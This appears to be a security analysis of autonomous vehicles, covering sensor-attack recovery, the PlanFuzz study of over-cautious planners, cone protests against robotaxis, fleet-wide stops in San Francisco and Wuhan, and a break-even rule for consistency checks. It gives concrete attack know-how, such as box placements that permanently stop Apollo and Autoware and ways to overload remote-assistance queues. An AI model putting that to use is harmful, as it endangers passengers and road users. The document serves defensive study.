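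Estimates from healthy sensors don't expire in this way, but relying on them leaves the vehicle with fewer sensors to check against each other. A car that ignores its lidar after a crude attack can no longer use it to tell that a pedestrian projected onto the road isn't real. An attacker could therefore provoke an alarm to remove one sensor, then deceive another. The second step would gain the attacker little if the car stopped after the alarm. The drone experiments with several sensors falsified their readings at the same time, so they did not test this sequence.

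Recovery can also be more dangerous than the failsafe it replaces. The drone that climbed to 18 metres did so because its recovery software had ignored a healthy altitude sensor. Provoking that response near a bridge or a power line could have caused a crash, whereas hovering or landing might not have.

A patient attacker may also cause harm before recovery starts. Dash and colleagues tried three stealthy attacks on a simulated drone protected by DeLorean. The first added random errors, and the detector caught it before it corrupted the data that recovery relies on. The second grew slowly and moved the drone 3.28 metres off course before the detector raised an alarm. The third switched on and off, evaded detection, and moved the drone 2.1 metres off course. The drone recovered from all three, but an error of 2.1 metres is large enough to take a car off a local road.

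## Cardboard boxes and traffic cones: stopping a vehicle whose sensors work

Recovery methods replace false sensor readings, so they cannot help a vehicle that detects everything around it correctly and stops anyway. In 2022, researchers showed in a simulator that two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane could stop a car permanently. A year later, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis with traffic cones. Neither method requires electronic equipment or technical skill, so they are a useful baseline for judging what a sensor attack adds.

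### When a stop is over-cautious

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws in planning software in *Too Afraid to Drive*. They expected planners to err on the side of caution, because a single fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or close its business. Their attacker may only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as a box, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian on the pavement or a car that obeys the traffic rules. Blocking the automated vehicle's path does not count, because the vehicle is right to stop.

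An automatic search needs a rule for deciding when a stop is wrong. Wan and colleagues call theirs a planning invariant. It names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects that the attacker may add, and states what the car should do as long as the objects stay within those limits. For a car following its lane, the rule is roughly this:

if every added object stays out of the lane and shows no sign of entering it, the car does not stop

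The team based these rules on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. Some of the resulting judgements are debatable. For example, a careful driver might well slow down for a person standing beside a crossing, but would not wait there forever.

### How PlanFuzz searches

Their tool, PlanFuzz, starts from recordings of 40 simulated drives in eight situations, including lane changes and junctions with stop signs. It adds objects at random and moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted position. For example, it moves a box that lands in the lane to just outside the line. The tool then runs the planner on the scene and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. It keeps the scenes that came closest, varies and recombines them, and repeats the process.

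The measurement matters because the planner's decision alone gives the search little guidance. Suppose the planner finds 2.30 metres of free width and needs 2.11. The car drives on, and would still do so if a box moved 5 centimetres closer and reduced the free width to 2.25 metres. A test that records only "drive" or "stop" would show no difference. PlanFuzz records that the margin has fallen from 19 centimetres to 14, so it favours scenes with the box closer.

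PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Without the measurement it took 208 seconds, and without the step that moves objects to permitted positions it took 165 seconds. A general-purpose testing tool that lacked both found no flaws in 24 hours.

The planner received the true position and size of every object, so perception errors cannot have caused the stops. PlanFuzz is a tool for developers. It needs the planner's source code, so an outsider could not run it on a company's private software.

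### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo and one version of Autoware, which also drove the car in the mirror experiments. They found nine flaws, seven of them in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | What the attacker adds | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (Apollo) | Objects just outside the lane lines | Stops permanently |
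| Following a lane (Autoware) | Objects outside the lane, up to 80 cm away or more | Stops permanently |
| Following a lane (Autoware) | Vehicles driving in other lanes | Makes an emergency stop |
| Changing lanes (Apollo) | A car following closely behind | Never changes lanes |
| Passing a stopped vehicle (Apollo) | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Stops permanently |
| Passing a stopped vehicle (Apollo) | A box off the road | Stops permanently |
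| Crossing at traffic lights (Apollo) | A person standing near the crossing | Stops permanently |
| Crossing at traffic lights (Apollo) | A person walking away from the junction | Makes an emergency stop, possibly a permanent one |
| Crossing at a stop sign (Apollo) | Parked bicycles off the road | Stops permanently |

Eight of the flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination. The team counts seven as permanent stops, including one that is only possibly permanent. The other causes an emergency stop.

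One flaw, involving the box off the road during a passing manoeuvre, is probably a programming error. The other eight come from safety margins or rules that are too strict. At a stop sign, for instance, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to leave. It includes any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, although even a motorway lane is only about 3.6 metres wide. Apollo therefore waits for bicycles parked off the road. It has time limits to prevent endless waiting, but two parked bicycles are enough to defeat them.

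The lane-change flaw also depends on one distance. Apollo treats the lane it wants to enter as occupied if part of a nearby vehicle is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If both lanes are 3.55 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the neighbouring lane has its near side 3.55 − 1.055 ≈ 2.5 metres from that centre. A car driving normally behind the victim can therefore make Apollo treat an empty lane as occupied. The attacker has to keep following within about 8 metres, which takes more effort than leaving two bicycles by the road.

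### How two boxes block an empty lane

Apollo keeps 0.4 metres clear beside each stationary object and needs a width of 2.11 metres for the car itself. Suppose a lane is W metres wide and a box stands g metres outside each lane line, where g is less than 0.4. The planner then calculates:

free width = W + 2g − 0.8

It treats the lane as blocked if the free width is less than 2.11 metres, which means if:

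W < 2.91 − 2g

Wan and colleagues give 2.7 metres as the minimum width of an urban lane. With the boxes 5 centimetres outside the lines, the real gap between them is 2.8 metres, so a car driving down the middle would have almost 35 centimetres to spare on each side. But the free width is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0 metres, which is 11 centimetres too little. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there.

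According to the calculation, the boxes have to stand within about 10 centimetres of the lines to block a 2.7-metre lane. A single box is not enough, since it leaves 2.35 metres. No pair of boxes outside the lines can block a lane that is 2.91 metres or wider.

Autoware keeps a larger clearance, 1.2 metres on each side. According to Wan and colleagues, two boxes can stop it on a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide, which is consistent with that clearance and a car about 1.95 metres wide. Most ordinary lanes are narrower than that. For a 2.7-metre lane, each box can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the line, where a passing driver would probably take it for litter.

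In a simulator, a car running the complete Autoware system began slowing as soon as it detected the boxes and stopped about 10 metres before them. It was still there about 30 minutes later, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never start moving again.

They also marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park and placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. A person drove a lidar-equipped car along the lane, and the team then ran the recorded data through Autoware's detection and planning software. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This shows that the flaw does not depend on a simulator's perfect data, although the planner was not controlling the car.

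The planner caused all of these stops. Perception was correct, no alarm went off and the car did not go into fallback. Adding a camera or a second lidar would not have prevented the stops, because every sensor would have reported the same two boxes in the same places.

### Making the planner less cautious

The seven Apollo flaws were still in version 6.0, the newest when Wan and colleagues published their results. A patch could correct the programming error, but the other flaws are harder to remove because the margins also prevent collisions. To let the car pass two boxes on the lines of a 2.7-metre lane, Baidu would have to cut the margin from 40 centimetres to less than 30, and the car would also pass closer to parked cars and people at the kerb.

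One alternative is a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room. Wan and colleagues left the design of such a margin to future work. If it worked, the car could creep between the boxes, and the attack would delay it briefly instead of stopping it permanently. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but that would give an attacker another alarm to provoke.

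These experiments tested open-source planners with hand-written rules, which were standard in the industry at the time. A planner trained on driving data may not have a fixed 0.4-metre margin, but it could still learn to be too cautious. The experiments therefore do not show whether a current robotaxi would stop for the same boxes.

There is some evidence that vehicles in commercial service behave similarly. Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video of a Waymo taxi stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The taxi requested remote assistance twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The in-car display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but they had no official explanation and the cause remains unknown.

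Making vehicles less responsive to cones has its own dangers. In June 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles after several drove into motorway construction zones, the Denver newspaper Westword reported. Any change that makes it harder to stop a car with a cone must not make such errors more common.

### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

In July 2023, ahead of a vote on expanding Waymo's and Cruise's robotaxi services, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable one of the companies' taxis. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group was campaigning against the expansion. The protesters expected each car to stay put until somebody came and removed the cone. Fortune (2024) later confirmed that residents had stopped vehicles this way.

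It is unknown whether perception, planning or a fallback caused these stops. The cone may have blocked part of a sensor's view, which the car's diagnostics could report as a fault. That would make the cone a crude sensor attack, and the protester would have provoked an alarm, perhaps without knowing it. Alternatively, the sensors may have correctly detected the cone as an object touching the front of the car, and the planner may have kept the car stopped to avoid driving into it, which would not involve a sensor attack. Either situation could also have led to a fallback.

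The stop may not have been over-cautious, either. A human driver would not set off with a cone on the bonnet, but could get out and remove it in a few seconds. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that unless a passenger or passer-by helps. Remote staff can recognise the cone through the cameras but cannot remove it.

### The man who trapped Waymos in Denver

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. By late November, the company had counted at least 30 incidents of people throwing eggs at its vehicles. A company investigator reported seven of them to the police and believed one man was responsible for all seven. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the man stopped in front of the vehicles and surrounded them with orange cones from the boot of his car to keep them from moving. He then threw the eggs and drove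 away.

The man's own car, a Toyota Corolla, probably caused the initial stop. The taxi behaved correctly by stopping behind a car that blocked its path, as a human driver would have. It is less clear what kept it there afterwards. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the taxis are programmed to treat cones as areas they must not enter. If so, the planner kept the vehicle in place. But this is the journalist's explanation, and the same article also attributes such stops to cones obstructing the cameras. Without an account from Waymo, it is unknown whether the planner, a sensor fault or a fallback prolonged the stops.

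Waymo temporarily took the affected vehicles out of service and estimated the cost of cleaning them at about $2,000, or roughly $67 for each of the 30 incidents. The estimate covers egg removal, so it is a poor measure of the cost of the stops themselves, which would include lost fares, staff time and delays to other traffic. The company reported no permanent damage. Its spokesperson called vandalism of any kind unacceptable and said Waymo would support whatever enforcement the police considered appropriate.

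### Why Denver prosecutors brought no charges

The Denver district attorney's office declined to press charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman Matt Jablow told the Denver Post, as Tangermann reports. The prosecutors considered it a civil matter, according to Slashdot. Waymo disagreed, counting the lost use of the vehicles and the cost of cleaning them as damage.

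The decision was not final, and Jablow told Denverite, a local news site, that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported that officials were still investigating on 3 December. The police had photographs and video of the man and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers, but they had not publicly identified him.

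In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo vehicles. According to the SF District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025), he allegedly jumped onto the bonnet of one vehicle and put a cone over its roof sensors. But he also allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor on other vehicles, and stamped on the windscreen of one with a passenger inside. Three of the counts were for damage of more than $400, and the fourth was for lesser damage by a person with earlier vandalism convictions.

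In both cities, then, prosecutors based their decision on damage to the vehicle. Someone who uses only cones does even less damage than the man in Denver, who left egg to clean off. A company can also sue, and Westword notes that Waymo sued two Bay Area residents in 2024. But a civil suit requires a named defendant, and no one had been named in Denver even after 30 incidents in front of Waymo's cameras.

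### What a sensor attack would add

Standing in the road in front of an automated vehicle can stop it at no cost, and Westword mentions people in California who did this. Discarded boxes are also free, and a traffic cone costs less than the 60 dollars' worth of mirrors in the phantom obstacle experiments. An attacker who wants to stop one slow taxi on a city street therefore has little reason to attack its sensors. A more complicated method is worth the trouble only if it works from farther away, is harder to notice, stops a faster vehicle or affects more vehicles.

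Many sensor attacks work only at close range. The electromagnetic interference that shut down two older lidars worked from no more than 50 centimetres, and an attacker that close to a stationary car could put a cone on its bonnet instead. An attacker could trigger malicious code in a lidar from much farther away, but would first have to get the code into the sensor.

Concealment is a clearer benefit. Waymo's cameras recorded the man in Denver, and anybody who approaches a robotaxi with a cone takes the same risk, but the tactical vehicle's emergency stop looked like an ordinary lidar fault. Roadside boxes can also be inconspicuous, because the attacker can leave them before the car arrives. Human drivers would pass without stopping, and a recovery crew might clear them away without suspicion. However, the boxes work only against a vehicle whose planner has a suitable flaw, and the attacker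 has to know about it.

Physical obstacles and sensor attacks differ most at high speed. Nobody can put a cone on the bonnet of a car travelling at 95 km/h, but the false GPS signals in the LD3 tests would have stopped a car in its lane at that speed. An attacker could drop a real obstacle onto a motorway, but it would endanger every driver, and witnesses would notice it immediately. A sensor attack can stop a single automated vehicle, but the stop is dangerous because the surrounding traffic continues at full speed.

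Cones are also slow, because someone has to carry each one to a particular vehicle. The man in Denver managed about ten incidents a month. Two boxes could stop every passing vehicle with the same flaw, but only at that spot. Stopping many vehicles in different places at once would require something they all depend on.

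## Many vehicles stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point that day, 829 Waymo robotaxis were driving in the affected area. Between them they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, and some blocked junctions, public transport and an ambulance. Without any attack, the cars had all met the same unusual situation within a few hours, and all relied on the same staff for help.

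### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance staff that it could go, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment, and it waited in place until they answered. The staff cannot drive the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but it normally proceeds once it has their advice.

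Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of its operations. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, based on calls to the city's emergency and information lines, fire department records and reports from public transport staff. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
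| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking firefighters, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
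| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped vehicles |

The overload could explain the later blockages but not the first, which firefighters met more than two hours before requests surged. Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not clear the cars already waiting in the road.

Waymo has published the number of long stops but not how long they lasted. It declined to disclose this at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The 829 vehicles made over 1,500 stops, almost two each, which SFCTA incorrectly described as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*,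 2026). Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA believes these records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work, but it admits that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's service resumed on Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

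### How the backlog builds up

Suppose an operator has 50 remote assistance staff and each request takes two minutes, so they clear 25 requests a minute. If 400 vehicles request help at the same moment, the last one waits 16 minutes in the road. The average wait is about 8 minutes, so the vehicles block the road for a combined total of more than 50 hours.

Requests that arrive gradually can cause the same problem. At 20 requests a minute, the staff keep up. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after an hour 300 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach a person. If the rate then falls back to 20, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. Such a delay may be one reason the reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

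An attacker could cause a backlog without stopping hundreds of vehicles. If staff can clear 25 requests a minute and already receive 20, six more a minute will make the queue grow, and cars that nobody has attacked will wait in it too.

Each waiting car also delays the traffic behind it. If a single lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and a robotaxi blocks it for 16 minutes, 160 vehicles arrive in that time. At 7 metres each, they form a queue 1.1 kilometres long, unless drivers turn off or overtake. Such a queue reaches back through earlier junctions and can trap other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Staff may therefore need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

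KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one operator for every 43 vehicles. If all 70 were on duty and took two minutes per request, they would need about 24 minutes to answer one request from each of 829 cars. This staffing may be ample on an ordinary day, since few cars need help at the same time.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Koopman thought that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles had trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Suspending earlier would have left fewer cars in the road, but the software also contributed, because it determined how often a car requested confirmation and where it waited for the answer.

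### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there need less confirmation. At the hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. City officials wanted Waymo's software to respond directly to messages from them telling cars to avoid an emergency scene, but the company would not commit to this. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

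Marking a region works for a power cut because the cause is known and the cars already have a safe rule for dark signals. A provoked alarm would be harder to handle. If a car reports that its position or lidar data may be false, staff cannot safely tell it to proceed just because many other cars have reported the same thing. Some cars might need a visit from a roadside crew, which is much slower than remote help. If 20 crews took half an hour per vehicle, 400 vehicles would take them ten hours.

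Other shared conditions have since stopped Waymos. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several stalled on flooded streets on 18 November and caused traffic jams. This time Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, and paused the service at around 11 am. That is close to what Koopman had recommended, though a storm is easier to prepare for than a power cut because it can be forecast.

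### The Wuhan stop of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, AP reported, citing the police. One passenger was stranded on an elevated ring road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of heavy traffic nearby. The police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

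The police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published a hundred days later, states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. But Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

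If the column is right, Wuhan was a purer case of correlated fallback than San Francisco, where Waymo's cars were waiting for advice and most drove on once they had it. In Wuhan, the fault that stopped the cars would also have cut them off from the staff who could release them. In the calculation above, the staff would have cleared no requests until the connection returned.

The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that China had suspended new permits for automated vehicles in April. China later resumed issuing them in some cities, and Apollo Go was operating again in parts of Wuhan by August. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would remove one shared cause of stops if the car can do something better than stop in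 its lane.

### Which sensor attacks could reach a fleet

Most jamming and spoofing affects one vehicle at a time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* that a false radar signal has to come from the target's own lane, because modern radars measure a signal's direction and can usually detect one that comes from elsewhere. A mirror could stop one car after another, but only at the junction where it is placed.

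Satellite signals are different because they are faint by the time they reach the ground, so one source of interference can affect every receiver in an area. The number of robotaxis that would stop depends on how much they need the signals. If jamming removed the GPS data from a car running Baidu's Apollo, its motion sensors and lidar could in principle keep it in its lane. Shen and colleagues found that false signals usually have little effect on Apollo's estimated position. Their FusionRipper attack had more effect because it exploited particular moments in one car's drive, but an attacker could hardly time that for a whole fleet.

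This evidence comes from open-source software and recorded drives, not from robotaxis in service. Li and colleagues warn that GPS attacks can disable lane-keeping and route planning, but note that most research on such attacks concerns drones. In an opinion piece on its site WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET imagines criminals halting robotaxi fleets for ransom and mentions GPS jamming, but offers no evidence that either would work.

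A consistency check could make area-wide interference more disruptive. Apollo's filter may reject a crude false position, but if cars compared GPS directly with lidar and stopped at a mismatch, the same signal would stop every car within range. The disruption depends more on how a car responds to the mismatch than on the check, since a car that discards the GPS data and drives on, like the one in Chen and colleagues' system, would not add to the queue for remote assistance.

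A shared flaw could affect even more vehicles, since cars with the same software tend to respond to the same input in the same way. The planted lidar code that stopped a tactical vehicle could in principle be in every lidar of that model, although Hallyburton and Pajic had to trigger it from nearby. The two cases on city streets suggest that an attacker might also target the power supply of traffic lights or the connection between cars and their operator.

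### Simulated effects on traffic

Li and colleagues found that research on sensor attacks mostly examines single vehicles and neglects surrounding traffic. They propose linking driving software to traffic simulators and describe scenarios for doing so, but report no simulation results of their own. In their jamming scenario, the car warns a human driver and probably holds its speed until the driver takes over, so the scenario does not represent a driverless taxi.

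*PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulates how one car's mistake could affect others by radio. The attacker paints a distorted picture on the road that looks like a vehicle from the height and angle of an approaching car's camera. The car brakes and broadcasts an emergency message to all vehicles within 300 metres. In the simulation, emergency messages go out ten times a second instead of once and overload the roadside radio equipment.

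Shuvo and Hossain measured how out of date safety messages became at their worst. Without an attack, it was 170 milliseconds. It rose to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles and 321 with 120, increases of 68% and 89%. These percentages make the delay sound worse than it is, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres in 151 milliseconds, the larger of the two increases.

The paper predicts that nearby vehicles would brake and change route, causing congestion, but it reports no travel times, queue lengths or collisions. The results also depend on two assumptions that favour the attacker. The first car detects obstacles only with a camera, so it has no lidar or radar to show that the road is flat. All the cars exchange safety messages by radio, and the others react to a warning that their own sensors do not support.

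A receiving car could check the message against its own sensors, but it would then need a rule for what to do when they disagree. If it brakes on the message alone, one false obstacle can stop every car within range. If it waits until it detects the obstacle itself, a false warning won't stop it, but a true warning about a crash around a bend won't give it any extra time. Shuvo and Hossain suggest that vehicles and roadside equipment could agree on whether a warning is real before any vehicle acts on it. That would also filter out false alarms, but it would delay the response to every genuine warning.

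## Whether trading deception for disruption is a security gain

A consistency check that stops the car can prevent a crash, but it also gives attackers a new way to stop the car. Whether the check makes people safer overall depends mostly on where the car stops and how many people would want to stop it.

### Integrity and availability

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) described a similar problem in intrusion detection systems, which learn to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. An integrity attack makes the detector classify a break-in as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed break-ins and false alarms, that the detector becomes "effectively unusable". An online textbook from eCampusOntario summarises the group's 2010 version more simply, saying that integrity attacks increase missed detections and availability attacks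 increase false alarms.

Deception is an integrity attack. A provoked alarm resembles an availability attack, but it fits the 2006 definition badly because the detector may have made no error. The car becomes unavailable while the detector still works.

The "allergy attack" is a closer match. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, studied software that looks for new computer worms, extracts a pattern that identifies them, and blocks all traffic containing that pattern. An attacker can send worm-like traffic that includes a pattern found in ordinary requests. The software then blocks those requests too, so the defence itself causes the denial of service.

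Testing each new pattern on a collection of normal network traffic before using it does not always prevent allergy attacks. In a later paper, Chung and Mok presented two that get past such a test if the normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Similarly, testing vehicle detectors on recordings of normal driving does not show how easily an attacker could set off the alarm.

### How the car industry rates an attack

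Car makers assess such threats with ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021. For each threat, a team describes the damage that could result and rates its safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The team also rates how feasible the attack is, for example by the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires. It then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

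The table applies this method to two attacks that use false GPS signals. The deception attack steers a car without a consistency check off its path, while the provoked stop halts a car that has such a check. The ratings are illustrative and assume the worst plausible outcome.

| | Deception, car park | Provoked stop, car park | Deception, motorway | Provoked stop, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
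| Safety | Moderate | Negligible | Severe | Severe |
| Financial | Moderate | Negligible | Major | Major |
| Operational | Severe | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The operational rating is severe in every case because the standard's example criteria give that rating to a vehicle that no longer works. In the car park, the check is a clear gain because a deceived car might slightly injure somebody at walking pace, while a stopped car only blocks the way. On the motorway, people could die if a deceived car leaves its lane or if another vehicle hits a stopped car from behind. The impact ratings are therefore the same, and the stop is easier to cause, so the check appears to increase the risk.

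A rating based on the worst outcome undervalues the sensor-disagreement check. A car that leaves its lane at 95 km/h is much more likely to crash than one that brakes to a stop within it, but the rating does not reflect this difference. A fair comparison also needs the probability of a crash once the attack has succeeded.

Ratings can also vary for no clear reason. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scores 42 threats with DREAD, a different method that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. GPS spoofing scores 3.8, a conflict between fused sensors 3.6 and blinding a lidar 3.4. Overloading a lidar to force the car to stop scores only 2.5, although it is almost the same attack as blinding one. The paper gives the forced stop the same damage score as GPS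 spoofing but rates it harder to reproduce and discover, without explaining why.

UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment for new vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, its processes for finding and reducing risks. For each type of vehicle, it must show that it has assessed the risks and taken proportionate measures against them. It must also monitor its vehicles for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

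The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages, interference with sensors and denial of service, so a manufacturer has to consider provoked stops. But it sets no limit on how many such stops are acceptable, and it lets the manufacturer decide how a vehicle responds to an alarm. The United States does not apply the regulation, so the robotaxis in San Francisco and Denver do not have to comply.

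### A break-even rule

Suppose a deception attempt on a car without the check causes a crash with probability p, and the crash does harm C. Preventing one attempt then saves pC on average. If a provoked stop does harm H, the check pays as long as:

provoked stops per prevented deception attempt < pC / H

Suppose a short delay to one taxi is one unit of harm and a crash is 1,000 units. If one deception attempt in ten would cause a crash, preventing an attempt avoids an average of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. If each provoked stop causes only a short delay, the harm per stop, H, is 1, and the check reduces total harm as long as there are fewer than 100 provoked stops per prevented attempt. If H is 50, that limit falls to 2.

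The average harm from a stop would reach 50 units if one stop in 20 led to a crash that did 1,000 units of harm. The Cruise investigation found about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. If each of those crashes did 1,000 units of harm, they would add about 1.3 units to the average stop. With one unit for the delay, H would be 2.3 and the limit about 43. But Cruise's taxis drove mainly on city streets, so this is weak evidence about the risk to a car stopped on a motorway.

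Speed explains much of the difference between local roads and highways. In the LD3 tests by Shen and colleagues, the cars averaged 3.8 metres per second when the alarm went off on local roads and 27.3 on highways. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 2 metres to stop from the lower speed and 93 metres from the higher one. The same check could therefore be a net security gain on local roads but not on highways, which is a reason to try varying the car's response by road type before abandoning the check.

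### What the rule leaves out

Preventing a deception attempt also stops the vehicle, which causes harm H. Counting that harm lowers each limit by one, which makes little difference to a limit of 100 but halves a limit of 2.

Ordinary false alarms also cause stops, and attacks may be so rare that false alarms cause more stops than attackers do. Suppose somebody tries to deceive a car in the fleet once every million kilometres, and the check raises a false alarm once every 10,000 kilometres. There are then 100 false alarms per deception attempt, which reaches the limit of 100 even if nobody provokes a stop.

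The rule also treats the number of attacks as fixed, although the check may change it. Some attackers may give up on deception because the check makes it too difficult, but this counts in the check's favor under the rule only if attacks that were never attempted count as prevented. Other people may start provoking stops because the check has made that possible.

H also varies between stops. A hundred stops spread over a year do less harm than a hundred in one evening, when all the cars wait for the same remote staff. An average also doesn't show who is harmed. The check protects the people in the robotaxi from being steered into a barrier, but a stop on a motorway puts the drivers behind at risk.

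There is also little basis for estimating how often people would try GPS and lidar attacks on the road, because the attacks in the literature are mostly experiments. The rule is more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for giving a company a final answer.

### Is a stop the lesser harm?

One argument for accepting disruption in place of deception is that stopping the car limits the harm. LD3 keeps the car close to its lane until it has stopped, whereas a deceived car may keep going until it hits something. However, stopping limits only the danger from the car's own movement, and other traffic may still hit the car while it is standing in a live lane.

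A stop is also easier to reverse than a serious injury. Most of the Waymos that stopped during the San Francisco power cut eventually drove on by themselves. But a delay can irreversibly harm somebody else, such as a patient waiting for the ambulance that one of those cars held up.

Alarms also make attacks more visible. If several cars report a GPS mismatch at the same junction, the operator can send someone to investigate, whereas a successful deception might leave nothing unusual in the records. But the alarm does not always reveal the cause, as the tactical vehicle's emergency stop showed. Even an identified culprit may face no penalty. For example, Denver prosecutors declined to charge a man who had trapped taxis without damaging them.

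The first argument against trading deception for disruption is that causing a vehicle to stop is easier than deceiving it. Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks cites a study in which sustaining a false prediction of another vehicle's movement for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. An attacker who only wants the sensors to disagree may not have to sustain the disagreement for long.

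A sensor-disagreement check adds little to attackers' ability to stop vehicles on a city street, where a traffic cone is enough to stop a taxi, but it adds much more on a motorway. The design of the check also matters, because LD3's alarm is harder to provoke than one based on a direct comparison with GPS.

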